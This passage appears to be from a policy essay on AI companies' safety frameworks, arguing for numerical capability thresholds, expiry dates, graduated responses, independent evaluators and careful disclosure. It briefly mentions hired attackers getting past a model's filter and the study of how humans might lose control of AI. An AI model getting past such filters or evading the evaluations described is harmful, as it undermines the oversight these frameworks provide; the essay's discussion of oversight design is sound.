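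These are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose, but much weaker reasons to prefer thresholds in words. To avoid crossing a numerical threshold, a company has to change its training or its test, and others may notice. For example, if a model's loss stays just within the limit while its scores on every other test jump, something is probably wrong with the limit. If the threshold is "meaningful" uplift, the company only has to interpret the word in its own favour, which leaves no trace. Mowshowitz, Ivanov and Kaplan could criticise perplexity so specifically because OpenAI had proposed a definite measure and published its figures.

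Designers of thresholds can also plan for gaming. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies adjust or relabel their activities to escape it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They would rather count some harmless work as risky than let risky work through. A framework could follow the same principle by publishing several numerical thresholds and requiring a full assessment if a model crosses any of them. OpenAI, for example, could publish in advance the test scores that already prompt it to investigate further.

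### Numbers fixed too early

A company can also set a wrong threshold in good faith because it knows too little, which is partly why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. Cotra worries that talk of verification puts "the cart before the horse", because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young that companies' claims about it are too general to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks the greatest need is for far more concrete evidence from both companies and outside investigators.

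Cotra is right about the order of the scientific work, but companies can adopt most of the six features before that work is done. A company can set a due date, name a decision-maker and keep old versions online without a theory of misalignment. It can also promise to produce evidence, for example by publishing every serious incident involving its internal agents within 60 days. Outsiders with internal access could check that promise today, and keeping it would help build the science Cotra wants.

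Only the measurable condition really depends on mature science. One way to deal with immature science is to give each threshold an expiry date. A company might set a threshold for six months and then have to renew it, replace it or explain why it had no better one. The first threshold would probably be wrong, but people could see the error and correct it.

### The price of declaring a threshold met

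Holden Karnofsky argued against Anthropic's old pause commitment on the grounds that a costly halt gives staff a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. This is also a serious objection to fixing a firm's response in advance, because a rule that discourages honest findings can leave outsiders knowing less than they would with no rule.

Graduated responses would weaken the incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. At an early threshold, the company might only have to publish its evidence within 30 days and invite an outside review. The next threshold could trigger restrictions on internal use, and only the last could trigger a halt. Staff would then have little reason to deny the early findings, and by the time a halt became likely, outsiders could judge a denial against months of published evidence. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed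 an early warning threshold, and a company should face only minor consequences for admitting a finding of that kind.

The company could also let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the final threshold. A voluntary evaluator is not ideal, since a company that dislikes the answer can end the relationship, and METR's pilot showed how that possibility affects even a careful evaluator. A regulator does not depend on the company's invitation, but regulators currently have less experience of testing frontier models than METR does. Until that changes, a company could commit to giving an evaluator access for a fixed term, say two years, which it could not end because of an unfavourable finding.

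### What detail gives away

Published detail can help attackers, but this risk applies mainly to published evidence. A list of the requests a filter blocks, for example, would help an attacker find one it misses. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a company must finish its tests by 1 March, that its chief security officer will sign the result or that it changed a clause in April.

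Even when disclosing evidence, a company can often publish the result without the method. It might report that hired attackers got past a filter in 2 of 400 attempts, and give the test date and the name of the organisation that ran it, but keep the successful prompts secret. Readers could compare the result with the company's own limit and with the result of its previous round of testing. If publishing a number would itself be dangerous, the company could report only whether the model passed and have an evaluator confirm it.

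Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess, because only the company knows how much a disclosure would harm it. The dispute over perplexity offers a rare chance to compare a company's claim of secrecy with what it later published. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of what it could not share publicly because it was commercially sensitive. Seven weeks later, Kaplan published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. This was compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement, because a loss curve shows how well training worked but not how to reproduce it. Still, once each company saw a good enough reason, it published figures of a kind that developers rarely share.
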